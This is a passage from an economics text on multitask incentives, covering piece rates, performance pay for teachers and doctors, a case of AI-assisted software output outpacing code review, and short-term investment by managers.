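The finding of no significant change in defects among piece-rate workers is also less certain than it sounds. Measured in logarithms, their estimated rise in defects was about half that of flat-wage workers, with a wide margin of error. But their defect rate stayed close to 0.1%, so any loss of quality was very small.

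### When the employer can see the quality

Whether the employer can see quality seems to matter more. Hossain and List ran an earlier experiment in one of the same factories, on tasks whose quality the managers could observe. Hong and colleagues report that a quantity bonus did not lead those workers to sacrifice quality. The comparison is unusually close, though the tasks were different.

Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, is the best-known case of a firm switching to piece rates. During 1994 and 1995 it moved its workers from hourly wages to piece rates, guaranteeing them roughly their old wage. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output rose by 20% to 36%, depending on what he held constant. More than half of the gain came from the average worker producing more, and much of the rest came from the firm attracting and keeping more productive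 people.

Economists often cite Safelite as a firm where quality did not suffer after the switch to piece rates. But Hong and colleagues point out that an installer who fitted a windscreen badly had to refit it at his own cost, which gave him a financial reason to be careful. Suppose that rushing saves ten minutes and a refit takes an unpaid hour. Rushing then raises his earnings only if it causes fewer than one extra refit in every six jobs. Safelite's contract therefore covered quality as well as quantity, though it penalised only the faults that came to light.

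The installers may also have had a lot of spare time. In *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, a case study by Hall, Lazear and Madigan, the chief executive complains that installers spent only two and a half hours of an eight-hour day fitting windscreens. His figure leaves out travel, and he had a reform to defend. If he was even partly right, installers could fit more windscreens by cutting idle time, without taking less care over each one. Effort substitution is weak when the extra work fills idle time.

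Shearer (2004), in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, made a more controlled comparison by randomly assigning nine tree planters at a firm in British Columbia to piece rates on some days and fixed wages on others. To keep the setting natural, the firm told them that it had not yet agreed a price per tree for certain blocks. The planters averaged 1,256 trees a day on piece rates and 1,037 on fixed wages. After allowing for differences between the blocks, he estimated that piece rates raised output by about 20%.

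Shearer discusses quality in only one sentence, where he says that the firm controlled the planting for quality and that there were no differences between the two pay systems. This could mean that the planting was equally good under both, or only that the firm's checks were the same. The same person monitored the planters throughout, and the firm normally had about one monitor for every ten workers, so a planter who buried seedlings carelessly would have run a real risk of being caught.

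The evidence from tree planting is mixed. In *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages, and Incentive Effects*, Paarsch and Shearer used payroll records from a planting firm in the same province to compare workers under both kinds of pay over nearly six months. Hong and colleagues list this study among those that give some support to multitask theory, along with one on how bus companies pay their drivers and one on nursing homes.

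In the one-period model, it makes no difference whether the employer can see the quality of the work if pay does not depend on it. But if a worker expects to keep her job, the manager can respond to poor work by withholding the better shifts, passing her over for promotion or dismissing her. The same concern for a career leads Kaarbøe and Olsen's teachers to teach to the test. When the employer can see quality, workers have an unwritten incentive to maintain it, which may be enough to balance a piece rate on quantity.

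Workers paid by the piece do not always neglect quality, however. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment by Al-Ubaydli and others in which workers on a piece rate did better work than workers on a flat wage. Those on the piece rate may have taken it as a sign that the employer was watching them closely. Hong and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hossain and Li in which a generous piece rate led people to improve the quality of their work, perhaps out of gratitude, although their income did not depend on quality. Some experiments in this literature used temporary or irregular workers, who may behave differently in a short job than permanent staff do.

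These comparisons come from different tasks, countries and pay schemes, and none varies visibility at random while keeping the job the same. Hong and colleagues have a good explanation of why their result differs from earlier ones, but it is an inference from a handful of workplaces.

Firms also choose how to pay their workers, which creates a selection problem. Lazear cautions that his evidence does not show that piece rates are good in general, since firms that keep hourly wages may do so because they get better quality or spend less on monitoring. Piece rates should then be most common in jobs where quality is easy to protect. If quality had collapsed under piece rates, the firm would probably have dropped them before a researcher studied it. Good quality at a firm that has long paid by the piece is therefore only weak evidence against the multitask model.

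### Doctors and journal referees

Fee-for-service pay resembles a piece rate, because the doctor earns a set fee for each consultation or procedure. A doctor earns more from two short appointments than from one long one, and may earn nothing for an hour spent training students or running a department. The multitask model predicts that doctors will see more patients and give less time to the unpaid parts of the job.

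Dumont, Fortin and others studied this question among physicians in Quebec, looking at time spent on teaching and administration as well as clinical work. Hong and colleagues count their study among the observational studies that give some support to the theory. Teaching time is a useful outcome because it measures a whole task that a doctor can reduce. A shorter appointment is harder to interpret because it may be worse or just more efficient.

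Some health insurers have tried paying for measured quality instead, which could lead doctors to neglect the aspects of care that earn no bonus. Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal looked for such effects in American managed care and, according to Hong and colleagues, found no noticeable change in either the rewarded or the unrewarded aspects. This is little evidence for or against substitution, because a bonus that does not increase the rewarded work gives doctors no reason to do less of anything else.

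Public reporting may be one reason bonuses sometimes have so little effect. American hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, must publish measures of the quality of their care. They already have reputations to protect, so a bonus for the same measures may add little incentive. James suggests this in a policy brief, which Hong and colleagues cite to support their own view that observation matters.

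In an experiment at the *Journal of Public Economics*, Chetty, Saez and Sándor found that paying referees, the outside experts who assess submitted papers, to meet a deadline made them significantly faster. According to Hong and colleagues' summary of the results, the quality of the referees' recommendations to the editor did not change, but their reports to the authors became slightly shorter. The editor knows who the referees are, but the authors do not.

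So referees seem to have put less effort into work that did not carry their names. But editors ordinarily read the reports to authors too, so the contrast is not quite between observed and hidden work. Length is also a poor measure of a report's value, since an author may learn as much from two pages as from three. The effect was also small.

### Software developers told to double their output

A recent case from the software industry shows how a count of output can miss a change in how carefully people check the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set its engineers a public goal in June 2025 to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues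 normally review before anyone merges it into the shared code.

He and colleagues mention no bonus for meeting this target. The pressure came from a public goal set by management, so the case only loosely resembles piece-rate pay. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces, the obvious way to inflate the count, would tend to shrink it. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. Crude manipulation of the count is therefore unlikely, although these figures do not measure what the additional code accomplished.

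The target probably explains only part of the rise in output. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, and rose mainly as each developer adopted AI tools and then used them more. Developers who had not adopted the tools faced the same target. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens when the measured work becomes much easier than of how people respond to an incentive.

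The target left out code review, since a merged pull request counts for its author and not for its reviewer. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer, which He and colleagues treat as a sign of substantive review, fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review filled much of the gap, as its coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

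People did not clearly put less effort into careful review, although this looks like effort substitution. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The total number of pull requests with a human comment rose by around two thirds, but a smaller share received careful review because there were about three times as many to check. AI tools presumably saved developers some time on writing code, and hardly any of it seems to have gone into careful review. The multitask model would predict this under a target that counts only merged code, though the same might have happened at a company without a target.

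Other research suggests that the strain is not limited to this company. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI to help with reviews had no less difficulty keeping up with them than those who didn't. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed around 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors accounted for much of it.

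As for code quality, He and colleagues could measure only some kinds. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

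The study did not measure the number of defects, failures of the software in use, or how easy the code would be to maintain. The changes that the company labelled as AI-written may also have been safer ones to begin with, which would make AI-written code look better than it was. A change that works today but makes the program harder to modify next year could pass every check in the study.

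## Do teachers rewarded for test scores neglect what is not tested?

Teachers do more test preparation when their pay depends on test scores, but their pupils do not always learn less of other things. Randomised trials in Kenya, India and Pakistan all found this extra preparation. Indian pupils also improved in subjects that carried no bonus, while in Kenya broader measures of schooling hardly changed. In Pakistan, pupils whose teachers earned raises based on test scores seem to have found learning less enjoyable.

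Critics call teachers' response to test-score rewards "teaching to the test", a phrase that covers several kinds of behaviour. One is effort substitution, in which a teacher moves time from untested content, such as music, to tested content, such as arithmetic, and the pupils do learn more arithmetic.

A teacher can also coach pupils in the format of the test. On a multiple-choice question with four answers, a pupil who guesses will be right about a quarter of the time, while a blank earns nothing. Teaching pupils to answer every question exploits distortion in the measure, because it raises their scores without improving their knowledge of the subject. Cheating, for instance by giving out the answers, does the same and takes hardly any time away from lessons.

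Researchers can measure how much pupils have learned by giving them a second test that does not affect anyone's pay. Better knowledge of the subject should raise scores on both tests. If scores rise mainly on the rewarded test, the gain on that test overstates what pupils have learned, which is called score inflation.

### High-stakes tests in American schools

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) summarises several American studies of tests that have serious consequences for schools. Daniel Koretz estimated that an incentive programme in Kentucky raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that decided teachers' rewards, but by much less on another test with no rewards attached. A gain of 0.5 standard deviations moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 69th.

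Chicago penalized low test scores by holding back the pupils and putting their schools and teachers on probation. Brian Jacob found that scores rose, especially for the skills on the high-stakes exam. Some schools also raised their scores by moving more pupils into special education, which changed who was in the ordinary classes without teaching anyone more.

Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for cheating in Chicago's elementary schools using signs such as a run of questions that every pupil in a class answered correctly. They estimated that 4% to 5% of teachers helped pupils cheat, and that cheating increased after high-stakes tests began. In Virginia, David Figlio and Joshua Winicki found that school districts put more calories in school lunches on test days. The extra calories may help pupils during an afternoon exam without teaching them any mathematics.

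None of these researchers could randomly assign schools to the high-stakes tests, so other changes in the same years may explain some of what they found. The gap between Kentucky's two tests is harder to explain this way, because a general improvement in teaching should have raised scores on both.

### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

Glewwe and colleagues also report a randomised trial at 100 primary schools in western Kenya. A Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered prizes to the teachers at 50 of these schools in 1998 and 1999. Each year, 24 schools could win, half of them for high scores and half for improvement. Every teacher of grades 4 to 8 in a winning school received the same prize. Prizes ranged from bed linen and a blanket worth about $26 to a suit worth about $51, or from 21% to 43% of a typical month's salary.

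The charity judged each school by its pupils' average score on the district exams. To stop teachers from pushing out weak pupils, it counted everyone who was in the school at the start of the programme. A pupil who missed the exams received zero for the English essay and 15 out of 100 in the other subjects.

As a check, the charity also gave its own exams, which were free and did not affect the prizes. The table shows how the prize schools differed from the comparison schools.

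| Outcome | First year | Second year | Year after the prizes ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula (standard deviations) | +0.13 | +0.22 | +0.03 |
| Pupils taking the district exams (percentage points) | +6.4 | +7.0 | −0.5 |
| Score on the district exams (standard deviations) | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Score on the charity's exams (standard deviations) | +0.05 | −0.02 | not comparable |
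| Pupils dropping out (percentage points) | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 |

The teachers responded to the prizes, but about two thirds of the second-year gain on the formula came from higher exam attendance. The exams cost about $2 to take, and some pupils normally stayed away. In a school where 60 pupils take the exams, seven more pupils with average marks raise the total as much as three extra points for each of the 60. Marks rose by less than two points. Persuading enrolled pupils to take the exams was therefore a good way to compete for a prize, even though it taught them nothing.

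Coaching probably explains part of the rise in marks. One of the charity's English exams mixed a few hard multiple-choice questions with many fill-in-the-blank ones. Pupils at the prize schools improved more on the multiple-choice questions, the format used in nearly all the district exams. There is also some evidence that the largest gains were in geography, history and Christian religion, where memorising facts just before the exam helps most.

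In the second year, headmasters at the prize schools were 7.4 percentage points more likely to report test preparation sessions. But the teachers still missed about one school day in five, as they did elsewhere. Pupils reported no more homework, although 75% of the teachers interviewed said they had assigned more because of the programme. This is a good reason to be cautious about what teachers say they do under an incentive scheme.

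Teachers at one school colluded with the exam monitors to help pupils cheat, and the charity disqualified the school for that year. An analysis of answer patterns found little sign of cheating elsewhere.

These results show strong distortion and little sign of effort substitution. If preparation had displaced useful teaching, attendance or scores on the charity's exams should have fallen, and neither clearly did. The preparation sessions took place in the evenings, at weekends and during holidays, so the extra work could have taken up teachers' free time instead of lesson time.

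The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss on the charity's exams, where the second-year result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.14 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.11. The difference in results between the two sets of exams is also not statistically significant. The charity's exams changed format in the second year too, so the effect of having no prizes is hard to separate from the effect of asking for written answers. In the first year, when both sets of exams were mostly multiple-choice, the gains were equally small on both.

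The gain on the prize formula disappeared once the prizes ended, as exam attendance returned to normal. It is less clear whether the learning lasted, because the estimate for exam scores in the final year is consistent with pupils keeping all of their gains or none of them. Glewwe and colleagues acknowledge that a permanent programme might have encouraged teachers to do more to promote lasting learning, although Kenyan teachers often transfer between schools and so would have had little reason to plan far ahead.

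### Subjects without bonuses in India

The best evidence against the fear that teachers will neglect what is not tested comes from Andhra Pradesh, India. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) report a trial in 300 rural government primary schools, which began in 2005 and lasted two school years. A hundred schools paid each teacher a bonus based on how much their own pupils improved in mathematics and Telugu, the local language. Another hundred paid all their teachers a bonus based on how much the whole school improved, and the rest paid no bonus.

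In the first year, teachers earned 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement beyond the first five. A 12-point improvement was therefore worth 3,500 rupees, a little under half a month's basic salary. The average bonus was about 3% of annual pay.

After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in Telugu than pupils in the comparison schools. They also scored 0.11 higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, two subjects that did not affect the bonuses. One teacher usually taught every subject to a class, so she could easily have taken time from science to drill mathematics. By the second year, teachers also knew that the science and social studies tests would not count.

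The gains do not look like the result of coaching. The bonus schools improved by similar amounts on questions that had appeared in earlier tests and on new ones. They gained both on questions that followed the textbook and on questions that required pupils to apply a skill in an unfamiliar way. In five of six comparisons, the gains on multiple-choice questions did not differ significantly from the gains on other questions. In the sixth, the second-year Telugu test, pupils gained more on multiple-choice questions.

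Science scores improved in the bonus schools even though teachers earned no bonus for them. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that pupils who had made unusual progress in mathematics and Telugu also tended to do better in science and social studies. After allowing for that progress, attending a bonus school made almost no further difference to scores in these subjects. In science, the remaining difference after two years was −0.05 standard deviations, significant only at the 10% level. They conclude that the schools did nothing different in the other subjects, and that pupils did better in them because they were better at reading and arithmetic.

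A child who can read the science textbook will learn more from the same science lesson. This raises the value of the measured work, B₁ in Holmström and Milgrom's formula, and so strengthens the case for a bonus. But it is not evidence that teaching Telugu made science easier to teach.

Another explanation, offered by Muralidharan and Sundararaman, is that many Indian teachers were doing little to begin with. A national study found that a quarter of primary teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were doing any teaching. In schools like these, a bonus can displace less good teaching, as with the teacher in the worked example who took no satisfaction in her work. The gain from extra work can then easily exceed the loss from dividing it badly between tasks.

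They add that exams are so central to Indian schooling that ordinary good teaching and exam preparation may be much alike. If so, drilling departs less from what the school wants. This may be true of mathematics exercises, but is harder to believe of subjects where pupils have to discuss or experiment.

The bonuses did not improve teachers' attendance, and observers on unannounced visits saw teachers actively teaching about as often in bonus schools (42% of the time) as in the others (43%). In interviews after the school year, however, 64% of teachers in bonus schools said they had prepared specially for the tests, compared with 32% elsewhere. Practice tests were twice as common, and 16% of teachers reported extra classes outside school hours, compared with 5%. These are self-reports, but pupils whose teachers reported practice tests and extra classes tended to improve more.

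The extra classes took place outside the normal timetable, as the Kenyan preparation sessions did. They may therefore have filled spare time, as the extra work at Safelite may have done.

Reading helps with science and social studies because both are academic subjects with written tests. Better reading does not necessarily make children more curious or more confident speakers. The Indian trial is therefore much stronger evidence that teachers won't drop subjects that don't count toward their rewards than that they won't neglect qualities that tests don't measure.

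### Test scores or a manager's rating in Pakistan

Brown and Andrabi (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, measured some of those qualities in a trial with 234 schools in a private school system in Pakistan whose pupils come from well-off families. For 2018, they randomly assigned each school one of three kinds of raise. In some schools, every teacher received 5%, while in the others, teachers received between zero and 10%, depending on how they ranked within their school.

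In some of the ranked schools, managers, usually principals or vice-principals, rated teachers and could decide what to look for. The others used test scores. They ranked each pupil's final result against those of pupils across the system who had started at the same level, then averaged these rankings for each teacher. Both kinds of ranked school had the same scale of raises, so the trial isolates the effect of the performance measure.

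The table shows how each scheme compared with the flat raise.

| Outcome | Raise by test scores | Raise by manager's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores (standard deviations) | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Love of learning (standard deviations) | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Average of all social and emotional measures (standard deviations) | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Test preparation (minutes in a 20-minute observation) | +0.58 | +0.11 |
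| Teacher's days at school in the year | +2.4 | +5.9 |

The test-score gains seem to reflect real learning under both schemes. The final test included questions on the previous year's material and questions from international tests, neither of which the school system used in its own exams. Pupils in the schools with test-based raises gained 0.19 standard deviations on the previous year's material and 0.12 on the international questions, both more than they gained overall.

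The survey measured love of learning with questions such as whether pupils enjoyed their classes and whether they gave up when work was difficult. The evidence that test-based raises reduced it is suggestive. The fall compared with the flat raise is not quite significant at the 10% level (p = 0.116), and the difference between the two ranked schemes is significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.08). Pupils under test-based raises were also more likely to want to change schools, and here the difference from the manager-rated schools is much clearer. The schemes did not differ significantly in ethical behaviour, inquisitiveness or attitudes to wider society. When researchers examine several outcomes, one or two may differ by chance, so it would be useful to replicate the result for love of learning.

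Video recordings of lessons show that under test-based raises, the time teachers spent on test preparation rose about five-fold but remained small, going from 0.7% of lesson time to about 3.5%. Lessons also became less centred on the pupils, and the classroom atmosphere became more negative, with more shouting and harsher discipline. These changes were small too, at around a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The stricter classroom may have done more to discourage pupils than the extra test preparation did.

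Raises based on managers' ratings improved test scores as much as raises based on test scores did, without the apparent harm. One reason is that managers also cared about test scores. When Brown and Andrabi asked managers to rate imaginary teachers, the managers gave improvement in test scores about twice as much weight as attendance or classroom control. Their ratings therefore rewarded academic progress along with other parts of the job.

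Teachers also thought they had more control over the manager's rating than over test-based pay, because many things besides teaching affect a pupil's results. In the earlier model's terms, the rating had less distortion and, at least in the teachers' view, less noise.

Pay based on a manager's rating can still distort teaching. Managers had set goals for each teacher before they knew which pay scheme their school would receive. Where those goals put more weight on test scores, manager-rated pay raised scores more but had a worse effect on pupils' social and emotional development. The second finding is significant only at the 10% level, but it suggests that teachers respond to what earns a raise, whether the raise depends on test scores or a manager's rating.

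Ratings also depend on how much managers know and how fair they are. Manager-rated pay had no effect on test scores when teachers considered their manager's ratings especially inaccurate. Brown and Andrabi also report that men received ratings about 10% higher than comparable women when the ratings determined raises. More frequent monitoring reduced this gap, and there was no gap when managers gave ratings only as feedback.

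The managers in this school system watched each teacher's lessons almost five times a year on average, about twice as often as American principals do, so a school whose principal rarely enters a classroom might not get the same results. Supervisors' judgement may also have an advantage outside schools. In a trial with agricultural advisers in Pakistan, *Hierarchy and Performance Pay* found that bonuses tied to digital activity counts mainly increased repeat visits to the same farmers, whereas bonuses that supervisors awarded under light oversight led to more farmer training.

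### Why did the trials give different results?

Teachers' workloads before the bonus may explain part of the difference between India and Pakistan. Teachers in the Pakistani schools already worked about eight hours a day, and test-based raises did not significantly lengthen their day. Any extra test preparation in class had to replace something else. Many Indian teachers had more room to add work. But the trials also differed in their pupils' backgrounds and the outcomes they measured, and neither varied teachers' starting effort, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

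The prize formula may explain why India and Kenya differed. Low effort cannot, since teachers were often absent in both places. Kenyan schools could gain a lot by getting more pupils to the exam. The Indian scheme counted a missing pupil as having made no progress or, in the second year, as having lost five points, a much milder penalty than Kenya's. Exam attendance did not differ between Indian schools with and without bonuses, so teachers earned their bonuses mainly by raising scores.

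The Kenyan prizes also went to whole schools, which may have weakened each teacher's incentive. In India, individual and group bonuses worked about equally well in the first year. By the end of the second, individual bonuses had raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations and group bonuses by 0.15. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that teachers may respond to a weak group incentive with low-effort ways of raising scores, but might make more lasting changes under a strong individual one. This is the reverse of the usual worry about strong incentives. They also warn that larger rewards could lead to more cheating, a concern that the evidence from Chicago gives some support.

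Muralidharan and Sundararaman mention two American experiments with teacher bonuses, in New York and Tennessee, that found no improvement in pupils' learning, even in the tested subjects. Like the health insurers' quality bonuses, these provide little evidence about effort substitution.

### Do the gains last?

Tests at the end of a school year may miss both benefits and harms that appear later. In the Kenyan trial, the gain in scores under the prize formula vanished within a year, which could mean that pupils had learned little of lasting value. Muralidharan and Sundararaman caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the effects of almost all education programmes seem to decay once the programmes end. They also cite research on smaller classes in Tennessee and on Head Start, an American preschool programme, where gains in test scores faded but pupils still benefited later.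 Glewwe and colleagues answer that gains from other programmes in the same part of Kenya did persist.

A study of performance pay for high school teachers in Israel followed pupils into adulthood. According to *Teachers' Pay for Performance in the Long-Run*, the programme had increased pupils' university education by a quarter of a year by the time they were 28 to 30. Its effects on employment and earnings were negative at first, when more of the pupils were still studying, and later became positive. Much of the benefit came through better results in high school, including in the matriculation exams.

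This is encouraging, because employers and universities have no reason to reward a score for its own sake. But higher earnings do not prove that the teaching made pupils more capable, since exam results also decide who gets a place at school or university. Glewwe and colleagues make this point about Kenya, where coaching may win a pupil a secondary school place that would otherwise have gone to another pupil. The successful pupil may earn more as an adult even if the country gains nothing. A pupil who reaches university through coaching may still learn a great deal there.

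Performance pay can also change who teaches. In *Attracting and Retaining Highly Effective Educators in Hard-to-Staff Schools*, Morgan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied a programme that offered substantial performance-based pay to highly effective teachers in the lowest-achieving schools. Achievement in these schools rose nearly to the district average. When the programme ended at some of the schools, effective teachers left at high rates and achievement fell immediately. Scores may therefore drop after a bonus ends because good teachers have left, even if what they taught was sound. That explanation is unlikely for Kenya, where the prizes did not significantly change how many teachers joined or left a school.

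## Why is investment easy to neglect, and what shows that it is?

Investment is easy to neglect because it may go unmeasured while the agent is doing it, and the agent may get little of the credit when the results arrive. These two problems often occur together, but either can occur alone, and fixing one can be enough to restore investment.

A truck driver who owns her truck faces only the first gap. Nobody records how gently she drives, but driving gently will get her a better price when she sells the truck. A chief executive who is about to sell his shares may face mainly the second. The company's accounts show what it spends on research, but the discoveries will come after he has sold.

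The clearest evidence of neglect is that farmers put less manure on land they rent than on land they own. The evidence on trucks is more indirect. Company investment also falls when executives will soon be able to sell shares, but it is harder to show that this does harm.

### An example with two periods

A worker has 10 hours in each of two periods. In the first period, each hour of production yields one unit of output. She can instead spend h of those hours improving her machine, which raises her output in the second period to 1 + 0.4√h units an hour. She spends the whole second period on production, so total output is

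(10 − h) + 10(1 + 0.4√h) = 20 − h + 4√h

Another hour of improvement reduces output now by one unit and adds about 2/√h units later. The loss and the gain are equal when h is 4. She then produces 6 units in the first period and 18 in the second, for a maximum total of 24.

If her pay depends only on first-period output, an hour spent on the machine earns her nothing, so she chooses h = 0 and the total is 20. If she also gets credit for half of second-period output, she chooses h = 1 and the total is 23. The table shows what happens as her share of the credit rises.

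| Credit for second-period output | Hours invested | First-period output | Second-period output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A quarter | 0.25 | 9.75 | 12 | 21.75 |
| Half | 1 | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| Three quarters | 2.25 | 7.75 | 16 | 23.75 |
| All | 4 | 6 | 18 | 24 |

Half the credit achieves three quarters of the possible gain, because the first improvements to the machine are worth the most. An employer who judged workers by first-period output would rank them in exactly the wrong order, because the worker who invests nothing produces the most in that period.

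With full credit for output in both periods, the worker invests the right amount even if nobody else knows how she spends her time. Her choice depends on how much credit she gets for one period relative to the other. If she got half the credit for each, she would still invest 4 hours, because she would give up half a unit of credit now to gain half a unit later. An employer who cannot fully reward future output can therefore encourage investment by rewarding present output less.

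Measuring the investment works too. If the employer can inspect the machine at the end of the first period and pay the worker 4√h, the value of the improvement, the worker will invest 4 hours even if she is leaving the next day. Paying her for the hours would be less reliable, since she could spend 4 hours beside the machine without improving it.

Both remedies have limits. Second-period output also depends on customers, colleagues and luck, so giving the worker credit for it exposes her to risk. She may also doubt that she will still have the job then. If she doesn't mind risk and thinks she has an even chance of keeping the job, a promise of full credit is worth only as much to her as half credit, and she invests one hour. Inspection requires a way to value the improvement, which the employer often lacks.

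### Employees and owners

Holmström and Milgrom's Proposition 2 covers an asset whose value depends on the agent's care but isn't tracked by any indicator. The agent divides his effort between producing output (t₁) and looking after the asset (t₂). On average, the output brings in B(t₁) and the asset gains V(t₂) in value. The principal can measure output, with some noise, and can pay α per unit.

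As with the home builder in Proposition 1, the agent's cost depends only on his total effort, and he works willingly up to T hours. Holmström and Milgrom also assume that T hours, divided well between the two tasks, are worth more than any amount of effort on one task alone.

When the firm owns the asset, the agent is an employee and gains nothing from looking after it. Any positive α would draw all his effort into the measured work, like the builder's bonus for punctuality, so the best contract is again a fixed wage.

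An agent who owns the asset keeps any gain in its value. If he received a fixed payment, he would put all his effort into the asset and produce nothing. This would yield a smaller surplus than employing him on a fixed wage. Holmström and Milgrom describe this as the reverse problem, in which an owner uses an asset too cautiously or spends too much time improving it. The principal has to pay well for output to balance the owner's interest in the asset. The best α is therefore positive whenever ownership is the better arrangement.

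In the two-period example, suppose the machine's gain in value is the extra second-period output, 4√h, and the worker can work more than 10 hours in the first period at a cost to her of half the square of the extra hours. On a fixed wage, she spends 6 hours on output and 4 on the machine, as the firm asks, and the surplus is 6 + 8 = 14. If the firm pays her even 0.1 per unit of output, she spends 10.1 hours on output and none on the machine, and the surplus falls to about 10.1.

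If the agent owns the machine and earns the full value of her output, she works 11 hours, 7 on output and 4 on the machine. The surplus is 14.5, minus the cost of the risk she bears. If the principal can measure output exactly, agent ownership is better as long as uncertainty about the machine's value costs the agent less than 0.5.

Ownership is therefore better when the agent is not very averse to risk, the asset's value is fairly predictable and the measure of output has little noise. With no noise at all, ownership produces the ideal result, because the owner receives the full return on both kinds of work. Employment never quite matches this, because the employee stops at T hours, but a fixed wage exposes him to no risk. Once employment is the better arrangement, more noise or risk aversion only increases its advantage.

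Holmström and Milgrom cite research on electronic components firms, many of which used their own salespeople in some districts and independent representatives in others. The best predictor of this choice was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. Firms tended to employ their own salespeople where measurement was hard, which fits the theory if the sales force also builds customers' goodwill.

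Fast-food chains of the time show a sharper contrast. Companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid the company at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, whereas the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. The restaurants were otherwise very similar. The theory can explain this difference in incentives, since the franchisee also owns much of the restaurant's long-term value. But the comparison is not a clean test, because the chains chose which restaurants to franchise and perhaps picked those hardest to supervise.

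### Cutting investment that investors cannot see

A company's share price depends on the profits that investors expect many years ahead, so a manager who owns shares should gain immediately from a good long-term investment. This might seem to solve the problem of credit. The economist Michael Jensen argued along these lines that managers are short-sighted mainly when they care too little about the share price.

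Stein (1989) showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* that this argument fails when investors cannot see the investment. In his model, a company's underlying earnings have a lasting part, which drifts over time, and a temporary part. Nobody can observe the two parts separately, so investors forecast future earnings from present and past ones.

The manager can secretly raise this year's earnings by b, which lowers next year's by c(b). For example, she might assign fewer people to look after clients, who will leave later. The first dollar she borrows from next year costs the company only the normal rate of return, and each further dollar costs more. The company is therefore worth most when she borrows nothing.

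She sells a fraction f of her shares this year and keeps the rest. Let i be the normal rate of return, and w the amount by which an extra dollar of earnings this year raises investors' forecast for each later year. An extra dollar of earnings then raises the value of the company's shares by w/i. She keeps borrowing until the cost of the last dollar, c′(b), satisfies

c′(b) = (1 + i)/(1 − f) × (1 + fw/i)

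If she sells no shares, f is zero, the right-hand side is 1 + i, and she borrows nothing. If i is 10%, w is 0.2, and she sells a tenth of her shares, the right-hand side is about 1.47, so she will give up as much as $1.47 next year to report one more dollar now. She turns down any hidden project that returns less than 47%, although shareholders would benefit from any that returned more than 10%.

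Investors understand the manager's incentives, work out how much she is borrowing and allow for it when they value the company. But if they expect her to borrow $1 million and she borrows nothing, they still subtract $1 million from the earnings she reports and conclude that the business is weaker than it is. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers never borrowed and investors never expected them to, but a manager whom investors trusted completely would gain by inflating her earnings.

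The problem depends on both gaps. Investors would mark down the shares to reflect the cost of the borrowing if they could see it, and the manager would bear her part of next year's loss if she kept all her shares. Aghion and Stein (2008) explicitly linked the problem to multitask theory, describing a firm's choice between pursuing growth and profit margins as essentially the kind of problem Holmström and Milgrom studied.

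Stein's model also explains why some firms can invest heavily without worrying about current earnings. A biotechnology start-up's losses this year reveal little about a drug it has not yet developed, so w is small. Earnings are more informative in a mature business, so its managers have more reason to inflate them. High share prices for loss-making start-ups are therefore weak evidence that established firms avoid this problem.

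Jensen also pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce investment, which he took as a sign that managers have no reason to hold back. Stein replied that short-sighted managers would accept only exceptionally good projects, so investors should especially welcome their announcements. A rise in the share price shows that investors like the projects managers choose, but we learn nothing from it about the projects they rejected.

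One company's experience suggests that the accounting treatment of an investment can affect how much a company invests. In 1980, the semiconductor maker Analog Devices set up a subsidiary to finance small technology firms. At first, Analog's income statement did not include these firms' running losses. A change in accounting standards in 1985 forced the company to include them, which noticeably reduced its profits. Its investment through the subsidiary fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986 and recovered only to $6.1 million in 1987, while its own research spending kept growing briskly. Stein presents the case as suggestive. The company could have had other reasons to cut back, such as disappointing results from the first firms it backed.

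Jensen's argument is also persuasive, because managers sometimes spend shareholders' money on projects that mainly benefit themselves. Stock market pressure can stop this waste, but it can also stop good projects that investors cannot see. Cuts in investment are therefore consistent with either view, which makes the evidence on companies hard to interpret.

### Manure on rented land in Pakistan

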